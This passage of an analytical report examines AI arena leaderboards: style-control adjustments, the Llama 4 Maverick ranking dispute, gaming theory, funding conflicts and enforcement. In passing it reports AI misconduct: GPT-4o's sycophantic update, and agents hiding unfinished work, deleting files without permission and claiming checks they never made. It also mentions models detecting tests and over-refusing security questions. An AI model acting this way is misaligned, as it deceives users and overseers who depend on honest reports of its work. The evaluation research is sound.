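Arena argues in its FAQ that a good evaluation should reflect a wide range of people, not just experts. In November 2025 it added a separate leaderboard, Arena Expert, based on the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specialised and detailed reasoning, and reported that these prompts separated the models more sharply. People who ask specialist questions are probably better at spotting a wrong answer, but Arena selects the prompts by their content, not by the voter's qualifications.

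### How style control works

Arena's main remedy is style control, which estimates how much length and formatting sway votes and removes that effect from the scores. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method in August 2024. It adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for four differences between the answers: length, and the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. The predicted chance that model A beats model B becomes:

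P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B) + g1 × z1 + g2 × z2 + g3 × z3 + g4 × z4)))

The scores here are on a different scale, and multiplying them by about 174 converts them to Arena's points. Each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each g is a coefficient that measures how strongly that difference affects votes. For length, z is based on:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

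Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. A 20-token difference gives 0.02 when the answers are 500 and 520 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 20 and 40. LMSYS then rescaled the four differences to make their coefficients comparable.

The adjustment fits the style coefficients and the models' scores together, but the ranking uses only the scores. In effect, the ranking estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

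For example, suppose A and B have fought 1,000 battles. A's answer was usually twice as long as B's, but sometimes half as long:

| | Battles | A's wins | A's win rate | Equivalent lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is twice as long | 800 | 512 | 64% | 100 points |
| A's answer is half as long | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0 points |
| All battles | 1,000 | 612 | 61% | 79 points |

Without style control, A leads B by 79 points. Style control adds a length term that raises A's lead when A's answer is longer and lowers it by the same amount when A's answer is shorter. A's lead is 100 points in the first case and 0 in the second, so its lead adjusted for length is 50 points, and length adds or subtracts another 50. A third model that led B by 60 points with answers as long as B's would rank below A without style control and above A with it.

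If model A's answers were always twice as long as model B's, their battles alone could not show how much of A's lead came from length. Arena therefore estimates one length coefficient from the battles between all the models and applies it to every pair.

### Which models moved

LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249 for response length. If it rescaled each difference into standard deviations, being longer by a typical amount added about 43 points to a model's score, enough to raise its win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 56%. Lists, headings and bold text added only three to five points each.

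The coefficient for lists was more than three times as large when LMSYS left length out of the calculation. Longer answers usually contain more lists, so that coefficient included some of the effect of length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of 137,113 votes on the French arena, notes the same overlap. This overlap makes the effect of a single feature hard to isolate, even if the features' combined effect is clear.

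The table shows how the adjustment changed the ranks of five models. (The leaderboard allowed ties at the time.)

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Small models with long, heavily formatted answers fell the most after the adjustment for style. This fitted the suspicion of users who had wondered why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and the Claude models so low. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but in its figures the model stayed in sixth place overall and moved only from fourth to third on difficult prompts.

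Adjusting for style can change a model's rank even when the ratings before and after adjustment are highly correlated. On the French arena, that correlation was 0.985. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 100 points, a model's adjusted rating would still typically differ by about 17 points from the one its original rating would predict. At the top of Arena's leaderboard, a 17-point gap can span several places.

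In April 2025 LMArena extended the method to emoji and tone. Length again had by far the largest coefficient, 0.238. The largest coefficient for tone was −0.043, for negative answers, and very positive answers had 0.029. Tone therefore seems to matter less than the raw win rates suggest, probably because cheerful answers tend to be longer or to come from models that voters like for other reasons. Emoji had a coefficient of practically zero (−0.004), so they did not win votes once LMArena adjusted for length, formatting and tone, although Surge AI lists them among the easiest ways to climb the leaderboard. With the extended adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

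At first, readers had to select style control to see the adjusted ranking. It had evidently become the default by August 2025, when LMArena made an exception for its new search leaderboard. As of October 2026, LLM Reference lists it as the default view of the main leaderboard. LMArena has published the code, so outsiders can run the adjustment on the votes it releases.

Arena has since applied the same technique to a bias unrelated to style. When it began inserting battles into ordinary conversations, voters favoured models from the developer whose model had written the earlier part. In May 2026 Arena added a term to adjust for this advantage.

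### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, after testing 27 private variants on Arena. In its launch announcement, quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, Meta advertised the model's low cost and a second-place score of 1,417 on the leaderboard. In the same sentence, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

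The experimental version wrote long, chatty answers full of formatting and emoji. When someone asked it the time, it replied with bold text, emoji and a list of options but did not answer the question, according to Surge AI.

After users complained, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and added the released version to the leaderboard. The Decoder reported on 12 April that the released version ranked 32nd (*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). It warned that score differences between models were often marginal, and noted that an older Qwen model ranked above popular Claude models.

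In a statement also quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena criticised Meta for not making it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". But LMArena also blamed a misunderstanding of its policy, which it promised to update. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the released version had no such tuning and therefore ranked lower. He gave this as a reason to be careful with benchmarks, and said that Meta would judge its models mainly by its products.

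The case also tested style control, which moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth, still far above the released version. Meta's tuning may have improved the content of the answers, but it may also have changed features that style control did not measure, such as tone. LMArena published its adjustment for tone later that month.

Arena now requires a model listed before its release to be identical to the released one, which prevents a direct repeat. The rule does not stop a developer from tuning the released model in the same way. Arena's April 2026 policy also allowed the developer of a public model to choose its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. A developer could use the prompt to request longer or warmer answers on Arena without changing the model.

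### What the adjustment misses and what it wrongly removes

Style control can remove only the effects of features that Arena measures. Headings are easy to count, but false confidence and flattery are harder to measure. If a model learns to praise every question, the four original style terms do not detect the praise, and any votes gained from it raise the model's score.

The adjustment can also remove too much, because length is sometimes a sign of quality. Suppose A's longer answers in the example above won because they included the steps of a calculation, which let voters check the result. Style control would still take 29 points off A's lead. LMSYS gave a similar example of a reasoning problem where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. Its method finds patterns in past votes, so it cannot separate votes for the explanation from votes for the extra words.

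Scale AI's leaderboard adjusts for loading time, length and formatting, and a model's rank can change considerably depending on which of these are included. Adjusting for loading time alone dropped the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering from second place to seventh. If users liked its answers because the extra reasoning had improved them, the adjustment penalised the model for doing what its developer had designed it to do. Adjusting for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth place to fifth. That adjusted ranking is more useful to a company that will put o3's text into its own page layout than to someone who will read it with o3's formatting.

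Using a single coefficient also assumes that extra length is worth the same for every kind of question. Arena found that style affects votes differently when models search the web, and in August 2025 it returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula while it studied the difference. The effect of style could also vary by question within the main leaderboard, since users probably value extra length more when they ask for a proof than when they ask for a capital city.

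Style control does little to protect against fake votes. Min and colleagues found that vote rigging still worked on a leaderboard that adjusted for length. An attacker votes for the target model whether its answer is long or short, so adjusting for length removes little of the effect.

Randomised trials would give better estimates, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run some. An arena could prepare two versions of an answer, one with headings and one without, and show each to randomly chosen voters alongside the same opposing answer. Any difference in win rate would then come from the headings. But voters might prefer the version with headings because it looked more authoritative or because they found what they needed faster, and only the first reason would justify removing the effect from the ranking.

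## Does optimising for style follow the same course as optimising for search?

Several times, Google adopted a search signal, website owners exploited it, Google corrected for this, and the owners moved on to something the correction missed. When Google learned to discount crude link farms, for example, spammers turned to sponsored articles on real websites. If arenas are following this course, we would expect developers to respond to style control by training their models in habits that please voters but that Arena doesn't measure.

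### How much of the cycle has happened?

Developers clearly treat arena scores as a target. In *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena*, Microsoft AI (2026) announced an image model by citing its rank and its 79-point gain over the previous version. At least one developer, Meta, has exploited voters' taste for style by customising its experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick to please them.

Arena has also corrected its rankings, introducing style control in August 2024, extending it to tone in April 2025, and adding a correction for false statements in July 2026. For the most recent correction, Arena labelled more than 2 million claims that models had made in about 170,000 battles. It then combined the labels with the votes in one Bradley-Terry calculation, giving factual accuracy a default weight of 25%. Arena expects that neither an inaccurate model nor an accurate but unhelpful one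 could top this ranking. But most readers may never see it. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), they have to select the correction in the leaderboard's filters, as they once had to select style control.

There is much less evidence that developers have shifted their efforts to features the corrections miss. Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, which would compare the length, formatting and tone of answers from models released before and after August 2024. Even a clear change would be hard to interpret, because developers were also changing their models for other reasons, such as teaching them to reason at length before answering. A better test would compare changes in the features Arena adjusts for with changes in similar features it ignores.

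Maverick doesn't fit the last step of the cycle well. Its answers relied on length and formatting, and Arena had begun to adjust for both features eight months earlier. However, Meta advertised the model's place in the unadjusted ranking. A correction gives developers little reason to change their approach while they can still promote the uncorrected score.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) provides some indirect evidence, using Arena's data to study how developers' strengths changed. Developers improved most in the categories where they lagged behind competitors, but kept their distinct strengths, and the group of leading models became more crowded. This is what one would expect if developers worked hardest where they had most to gain. But they would also catch up in their weak areas if techniques spread between companies, and getting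 better at a category of task is different from exploiting a loophole in the leaderboard.

### When does a change count as gaming?

The theory of strategic classification deals with people who change themselves to suit the rule that judges them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school used this to choose pupils, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The researchers call this gaming, which they define as gaining an unintended advantage by methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. Training a model to write in a style that voters like could fit that definition.

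In their model, a "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. A "Contestant" sees the rule and can change at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so the Contestant will change if doing so turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2.

Suppose the school wants pupils whose parents originally had more than 50 books, and each new book costs parents 0.1. They will buy up to 19 books to get their child accepted. If the school requires 51 books, families with as few as 32 will buy enough to qualify. If it requires 70, only families that started with more than 50 will find it worthwhile to qualify, so the school gets the pupils it wanted. But families with 51 to 69 books now have to buy useless ones, and a family with 60 that refuses loses its place. An arena that assumed every developer was padding its answers would similarly penalise those that weren't.

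Hardt and colleagues judge the Jury by how well it classifies people as they were before they changed. Their model therefore cannot account for real improvement, such as a child learning from reading the new books.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes improvement, which raises the quality that a rule is meant to predict, from gaming, which raises only the prediction. On an arena, adding the steps of a calculation so that users can check the result would be improvement, while adding three paragraphs of repetition would be gaming, even if both made the answer equally long and won the same number of votes.

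To apply this test, an arena has to decide what its votes are meant to predict. If it wants to know only which answer people prefer at the time, any change that wins honest votes is an improvement. If it wants to know which answer serves them better, it needs evidence besides the votes. Designing incentives for improvement is at least as hard as working out cause and effect, according to research summarised in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020). The paper itself is more hopeful, arguing that when people change a feature to satisfy an evaluator's rule, the evaluator can see whether the outcome changes too, and so learn which features matter.

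### Why developers might never stop training for the test

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) examines what happens when developers compete on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. Each model has an underlying quality that the benchmark's designer can't see. Its developer can raise the score by training specifically for the benchmark, but each extra bit of training costs money and raises the score by less than the last. The developer's reward depends only on the model's rank.

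Suppose developer A's model is slightly better than developer B's. First place is worth 10 more than second, and B can overtake A by spending 1 on training for the benchmark. If neither is spending anything, B will spend 1 and take the lead. A will then spend a little to win it back. B's spending now achieves nothing, so B may as well stop. But then A doesn't need to spend anything either, and once A stops, B can overtake again for 1.

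The game has no Nash equilibrium, because whatever the two developers are doing, at least one would gain by changing. Chen and colleagues proved that there is no equilibrium whenever a developer can overtake the model directly above for less than the higher rank is worth. If no developer can, there is a stable outcome in which nobody trains for the benchmark and the ranking matches the models' quality. The danger in their game is therefore an endless race, not a stable ranking in the wrong order.

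The top of Arena's leaderboard probably meets the condition for such a race, because the models there are only a few points apart and companies advertise their ranks. However, Chen and colleagues assume that developers know their rivals' quality and that luck doesn't affect scores. On an arena, a developer might spend money to gain three points and then lose them to chance.

Their remedy is "tune-before-test", in which the designer trains all the models on the same data from the benchmark before scoring them. A developer that has already trained for the benchmark then has little advantage, because the other models have caught up and its own model gains little from further training.

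Chen and colleagues tested the remedy on five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, using a benchmark in which models work out what a pronoun refers to. Without the remedy, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. After the designer had trained every model for 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would have taken 384,668 extra steps, a figure extrapolated from fitted curves. The experiment used models from a single family and treated size as a proxy for quality. The researchers also acknowledge that the remedy requires extra computing time from the designer and may partly measure how well a model adapts to training.

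Arena could not easily copy this remedy because it would need permission to train proprietary models, and its users would then be comparing versions that nobody could buy. Style control has a similar aim but uses calculation instead of training.

### What training on votes does

Singh and colleagues studied private testing and also whether a developer could gain by training on arena data. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They argued that this advantage favoured the largest developers, because Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from arena battles.

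LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with answers judged by an AI model, so the result did not show what would happen with human voters. This criticism is fair. The change in win rate would be worth about 200 points on Arena's scale, but the experiment does not show that the model would have gained close to that in live battles. Arena (2026) also reported in September that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than humans did.

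But Arena's later work suggests that Singh and colleagues were right about the direction of the effect, at least for images. In October 2026, Arena described training image models on 5 million of its votes, combined with explicit scoring criteria. The training lifted one model, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on the live leaderboard. Because Arena used both, the result doesn't show how much the votes contributed. It also doesn't show whether the pictures became more useful or just more attractive at first glance.

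In one well-documented case, user approval made ChatGPT worse. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. As OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

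The update had added a new reward to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI chose to trust the users over the testers, which it later called the wrong call. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

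OpenAI had changed several things at once, and said only that user feedback had probably amplified the problem. The feedback did not come from an arena, although OpenAI's trials with users normally include side-by-side comparisons similar to arena battles. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. An arena has the same weakness, because its users usually vote within minutes and never report whether they acted on the answer or regretted it.

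### The case against the comparison

People's preferences are part of what an arena sets out to measure, whereas extra links do not themselves make a page more useful to searchers. If two answers contain the same facts, users are right to choose the one that is easier to read. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may also reasonably prefer one that is pleasant. On this view, a developer that improves its model's style is more like a website owner who makes pages load faster than like one who buys links.

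LMArena argued in 2025 that any non-trivial rise in a model's score has to come from substantial improvements. An experiment that Arena described in November 2026 lends this some support. Arena used AI agents to try out apps that a model had built. Training a model with rewards from these trials alone raised its score by 50 Arena points, which suggests that working software wins votes.

Developers also have more to lose than most spammers, because an AI company needs its customers to come back. LMArena publicly criticised Meta within days of Maverick's release, and OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update even though the users in its trial had liked it.

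It is also uncertain how much developers distort conventional benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities separately on benchmarks whose results leading developers had published and on other benchmarks, and found no statistically significant difference. This is only modestly reassuring, because a developer can train for a benchmark without publishing its result, and the study did not look at votes.

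These arguments show that pleasing voters is often legitimate, but Arena itself doesn't treat preference as the whole of quality, or it would have no reason to adjust for length or check facts. Voters who prefer a clear layout have received something of value, unlike those who prefer a confident falsehood, who would probably change their votes if they learned the truth.

Reputation also protects less against style tuning than against fraud. J.C. Penney was involved in link spam despite being a household name. A developer caught casting fake votes would be disgraced, but one that made its model slightly more flattering could say, perhaps sincerely, that users preferred it. OpenAI acted quickly because the change was obvious, but a small change in each of ten updates might have gone unnoticed.

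### Are Arena's new signals harder to game?

Google added clicks and human raters to links because no single signal was enough. Arena has likewise begun to use several signals to rank agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its agent leaderboard launched in June with five signals based on what happens during the work (Arena, 2026). Arena assigns models to sessions at random so that a model can't score well just because people with easy tasks choose it. The table lists a possible weakness of each signal.

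| Signal | Source of the evidence | How an agent might score well without doing better work |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user clicks "approve" | Present unfinished work as finished |
| Praise or complaint | The user's messages | Flatter the user |
| Response to correction | Whether the user accepts the fix | Claim convincingly to have fixed the mistake |
| Recovery from errors | The computer's response to commands | Follow a failed command with a trivial one that works |
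| Invented tools | Attempts to use a tool that doesn't exist | Use fewer tools |

Arena has observed agents hiding unfinished work, which it calls "bluffing", but the other weaknesses are hypothetical. Three of the five signals still depend on the user's opinion, so a charming agent could gain from them much as a charming chatbot gains votes. The other two come from the computer and aren't affected by charm, but they cover only a small part of what makes an agent useful. Arena revised the signals and their definitions in November 2026, which may also make it harder for developers to train for them.

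Another of Arena's new measures moves in the opposite direction. Since July, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), its AutoEvals have ranked models using programs trained to predict users' preferences. Google similarly built Panda from raters' opinions. Programs like Arena's can inherit voters' biases, and a developer that built a similar program could use it to test a model millions of times without casting a vote.

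On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which compared 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. It measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion", which means falsely claiming to have finished a task. Some failures were serious, such as deleting files without permission or reporting checks the agent never made.

These signals address the main weakness of votes, because they can count against an agent even when its user is satisfied. For example, a deleted file can lower an agent's score however polite the agent was. But an index can include only detected deception, so an agent could improve its score either by becoming more honest or by lying more skilfully. It could also avoid unauthorised actions by attempting less.

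IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that when Arena raised money that October, it argued that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested. The Alignment Index avoids this problem by using real work, but Arena's first safety leaderboard for agents, published on 3 December, still has it. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to each of 15 models with downloadable weights, on computers with no internet connection. Other AI models marked the results.

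On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They carried out 28.8% of the requests at least once in five attempts. The differences between models are far larger than the gaps between leading models in the Text Arena, so a developer would find it harder to gain places through luck. But a developer could train its model to refuse anything that resembled the 735 requests. A model that refused every question about computer security would do very well on that part of the test but be useless to people who defend networks.

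## Who enforces the rules, and who pays the enforcer?

Catching cheaters deters others only if the cheaters lose something. Google and Arena can both remove an offender from their rankings, but Google can do so more freely because it has hundreds of billions of other pages to show.

### What removal costs each side

In February 2006, Google removed BMW's German website from its results for using doorway pages. In 2012, it demoted the download page for its own browser, Chrome, for at least 60 days because a paid blogger had linked to it without the required tag. This suggests that Google was willing to apply its rules to itself, although the penalty posed little threat to Chrome.

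BMW's site returned to Google's results within days, after the company removed the offending pages. Google had a reason to act quickly, because people who search for BMW and can't find it will think less of the search engine. Google can much more easily impose long penalties on sites that its users wouldn't miss.

Most leading developers on Arena are in BMW's position, because few people would trust a ranking of the best AI models that left out OpenAI or Google. Arena also needs the developers' cooperation. Whenever someone uses the site, Arena has to send requests to outside companies' models (Zhang, 2025, *LMArena*). If Arena banned the developer of a proprietary model, it would lose a product that its users come to try.

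### What Arena's policy allows

Under the April 2026 policy, Arena removes a model listed before its release if the developer doesn't make it public within two weeks or releases a different version. It also removes models that become unavailable within 30 days. A removed model can return once Arena re-evaluates it. Arena's current policy keeps these penalties.

Neither version provides for fines, bans or a waiting period, and neither mentions developers who cast or buy votes for their own models. Removal therefore mainly sets a developer back by the time it takes to collect at least 1,000 new votes. That delay could still hurt during a launch, when a high rank is most useful.

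There seems to be no public case of Arena banning or suspending a developer for breaking its rules. In the best-known dispute, over Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, LMArena issued the public criticism that Willison quotes but announced no penalty. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* notes that Meta had openly labelled the model as experimental, so it is debatable whether Meta broke a rule.

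Publicity probably hurt Meta more than a temporary removal would have. Readers could see that the model people could download ranked 32nd, not second.

Arena would find it harder to punish a developer for fake votes. If it demoted every model that received them, a developer could get a competitor's model demoted by buying fake votes for it, just as people bought bad links for rival websites. Deleting the votes avoids this problem. To punish the developer as well, Arena would need evidence of who was responsible, such as payments or accounts that it could trace to the developer's staff.

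Arena could also suspend an offender from private testing. The developer would lose a valuable service and readers would still see all its released models, but Arena might be turning away a paying customer.

### Would blocking more attacks deter them?

An arena that rarely punishes anyone has to rely on making attacks fail. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) uses game theory to examine when this works. It models sellers who plant text on web pages to get an AI search engine to recommend their products.

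Two identical sellers share a market worth 1 in each round. If neither attacks, each gets half. If only one attacks, it takes the whole market with probability p, and otherwise they still share it equally. An attack costs c whether or not it succeeds. If both attack successfully, users lose trust in the search engine and the market shrinks to a fraction β of its value, which the sellers share.

Hu first assumes that once either seller attacks, both will attack in every later round. The sellers hold back only if they care enough about future profits:

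δ ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²)

Here δ is the value of a dollar earned next round compared with a dollar earned now. A higher cost always makes restraint easier, but a lower success rate can make it harder.

Suppose c is 0.04, β is one-third and δ is 0.6. A seller that never faces or makes an attack earns a total of 0.5/(1 − 0.6), or 1.25, after discounting future profits. The formulas give these totals for a seller that attacks first:

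| Chance that each attack succeeds | Total for the first attacker | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.195 | Hold back |
| 50% | 1.275 | Attack |
| 20% | 1.230 | Hold back |

A defence that lowers the success rate of attacks from 90% to 50% makes attacking profitable. At 90%, the first attack usually works, but the sellers then do so much damage to the market that attacking isn't worthwhile, whereas at 50% they do less damage.

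A cap on the success rate of attacks may also achieve nothing. If sellers can choose how strong an attack to make, in this example they will choose one that succeeds 50% of the time, because it earns the most, so a 70% cap makes no difference. The cap would have to fall below about 28% to make holding back more profitable. Hu also shows that if weak attacks cost almost nothing, even a cap close to zero may not stop them.

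The paradox in the table depends on sellers fearing retaliation, but someone who rigs votes to win a single bet has no reason to fear it. In Hu's model, a single attack with no later consequences earns p/2 − c more than holding back, so lowering the success rate p always makes attacking less attractive.

Developers on an arena are also unlikely to restrain one another in the way Hu describes. Hu's basic model assumes that each seller can see whether the other attacked, but a developer cannot easily tell a rival's fake votes from honest ones. Hu acknowledges that restraint would be harder to maintain if sellers could see only the resulting rankings. A developer on a leaderboard with dozens of competitors might not know whom to retaliate against.

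Vote rigging also differs from Hu's attacks because it can partly succeed. If a filter removes half of the fake votes, an attacker can cast twice as many. In the earlier example with $1 accounts and CAPTCHAs, lifting a model from fifth place to first would then cost about $5,400 instead of about $2,900, which is still a small sum for a large company.

Hu's recommendation to penalise attackers even when they fail is more useful for arenas. Suppose first place is worth $1 million to a developer, and an attack costs $5,400 and has a 50% chance of success. The expected profit is about $495,000. If the arena has a 10% chance of catching the developer, the penalty must cost almost $5 million to remove that profit. Temporary removal is unlikely to cost that much, but a public scandal might.

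### Does advertising weaken Google's interest in good results?

In 1998, Google's founders, Brin and Page, warned that search engines funded by advertising, as Google later was, would probably favour advertisers over searchers. They also pointed out that people who find what they want in the ordinary results have less need for advertisements. Their example was a search for "cellular phone" on their prototype, whose top result was a study of the dangers of using a phone while driving. They thought a search engine that took money from phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

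In August 2024 the court in the U.S. antitrust case found that Google had a monopoly in general search. As evidence, it cited a 2020 study in which Google concluded that it could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. The court did not find that Google had deliberately filled its results with spam, and it described Google as the best search engine available.

In a 2019 email published as evidence in the case, Ben Gomes, then Google's head of search, wrote that his team was getting more involved with advertising than was good for the product.

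Google has mixed incentives to fight spam. A searcher who keeps finding spam may stop using Google, and the company has demoted content farms that displayed its own advertisements. But the less likely searchers are to leave, the less Google loses when quality declines. Arena has a different problem because its revenue comes from the companies it ranks.

### Arena's paying customers

According to Zhang, Arena began with volunteers, academic funding and sponsors, including the investment firms a16z and Lightspeed. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and launched its paid service, AI Evaluations, that September.

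| Date | Annualised revenue | Company valuation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $30 million | $1.7 billion |
| June 2026 | $100 million | Not announced |
| October 2026 | More than $100 million | $3.1 billion |

The valuations and the October revenue figure come from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), published by HedgeCo.Net. Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a whole year, so $100 million means roughly $8 million a month, not that customers have committed to spending the full amount. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's chief executive acknowledged that customers pay for what they use and that the revenue is not recurring. A developer unhappy with its rank could therefore cut its spending quickly.

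Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* identifies the conflict of interest, which is that the developers who pay Arena for private evaluations also compete on its public leaderboard. Arena's business depends on people believing that nobody can buy a better rank, so even the appearance of bias could harm it. Before the paid service existed, Singh and colleagues had already accused Arena of favouring a few large developers, so suspicion doesn't require a direct payment.

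Arena says its public evaluation is free and neutral. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, thanked voters for sustaining a "free and independent platform". When Arena raised money in October, it argued that the world needed a neutral third party to test AI, according to IT之家. Its listing policy mentions no fee. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena said that any developer could submit as many models as its capacity allowed.

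This answers the simplest version of the charge, that developers buy their scores. Arena would also take a great risk by altering a customer's score, because one leaked message could destroy the trust its sales depend on. But Arena also decides who gets scarce testing capacity, when to retire an older model and how many fresh votes are enough, and it could favour a customer in these decisions without changing any votes.

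Customers might also benefit even if Arena treats everyone equally. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the paid service includes samples of the user feedback behind the results, so that developers can check the results. A developer could study these samples to learn what voters like. Arena's policy provides for sharing conversations with any developer that tests an unreleased model, so non-customers get some data too. It isn't clear how much more a paying developer receives.

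Bond ratings provide some evidence that the source of payment matters. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's during those years. After Standard & Poor's also began charging the companies, its ratings rose to match. Rating a bond involves more judgment than counting votes with a formula, so the effect on Arena's scores should be smaller. The comparison applies better to decisions that Arena's staff make themselves.

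Nobody has shown that a payment changed a model's rank on Arena. The company could make this easier to check by naming the developers that buy its evaluations. Outsiders could then see whether customers' models appeared in more battles or stayed on the leaderboard longer than similar models from other developers.

### Can anyone else pay for a leaderboard?

Other voting leaderboards are funded differently, but most have some connection to the companies they rank. Design Arena, which compares models on design tasks, had about 5.3 million users in August 2026. According to Sacra's *Design Arena*, most of its revenue comes from a few business customers, including leading AI developers. With about ten employees, it may be even less able than Arena to risk losing one of these customers.

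Scale AI can fund its leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, from its other businesses. But it sells data services to AI developers, and Zhang reports that Meta bought a 49% stake in it in June 2025. Anyone worried about Arena's customers has at least as much reason to worry about a developer owning almost half of Scale.

Yupp tried much the same business as Arena, letting people use several models for free and selling evaluations to developers. IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026) reports that Yupp attracted more than 1.3 million users and some AI laboratories as paying customers, but announced on 31 March 2026 that it was closing because it had not found enough demand. Its large audience was not enough to support the leaderboard, and its closure leaves readers with one fewer ranking to check Arena's against.

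The French government pays for its own arena, compar:IA, so the arena doesn't need money from developers. But governments can have favourites too. When compar:IA published its first ranking in November 2025, a model from the French company Mistral came first. This isn't evidence of interference, since French-speaking voters may simply have preferred the model's answers, but it shows that public funding doesn't remove the appearance of a conflict of interest.

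Universities and charities could also run arenas, as Berkeley's researchers originally did. But costs rise with popularity, because somebody has to pay for every answer. A small public arena might still be a useful check on a large commercial one.

### When a rule against spam is itself challenged

Companies that lose their place in a ranking sometimes go to court. Search King, an Oklahoma company that sold links on highly ranked websites, sued Google after its PageRank fell in 2002. A federal court dismissed the case in 2003. It held that PageRank scores were opinions about the importance of websites and that the U.S. Constitution protected them as free speech.

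Arena might make the same argument if a developer sued over its rank. But Arena publishes its formula and presents its scores as measurements of how people voted, so a court might treat a false score as a misstatement of fact. The court in Search King's case didn't decide whether a dominant search engine can break competition law by demoting a business.

European law gives Google less freedom. On 13 November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's policy on site reputation abuse. Under this policy, Google demotes pages that other companies publish on a trusted site to exploit that site's rank. A year earlier, Google had tightened the policy so that such pages could break it even if the site's owner supervised them closely. The Commission was concerned that Google was penalising a common and legitimate way for publishers to fund journalism.

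The investigation falls under the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest online platforms to treat businesses fairly and without discrimination. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, or 20% for repeated violations. It planned to finish the investigation within 12 months.

Google called the investigation misguided and argued that the policy stops spammers from paying publishers to borrow their reputation. It also pointed out that a German court had rejected a similar complaint and found the policy reasonable.

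A newspaper's coupon section may mislead searchers about who chose the offers, but the income may pay for reporting they value. Google sells advertising to many of publishers' commercial partners, so a rule that cuts publishers' income from those partners can look self-serving even if it improves search results.

The Digital Markets Act applies only to companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, normally because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and a very large turnover or market value. Arena is too small, with a little over 10 million monthly visitors worldwide in June 2026. But if Arena suspended a developer that didn't buy its evaluations and spared a customer, the suspended developer would have an obvious complaint. Arena could answer it more easily if it had clear penalties, gave reasons for each decision and offered a way to appeal.

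### Does any law cover fake votes?

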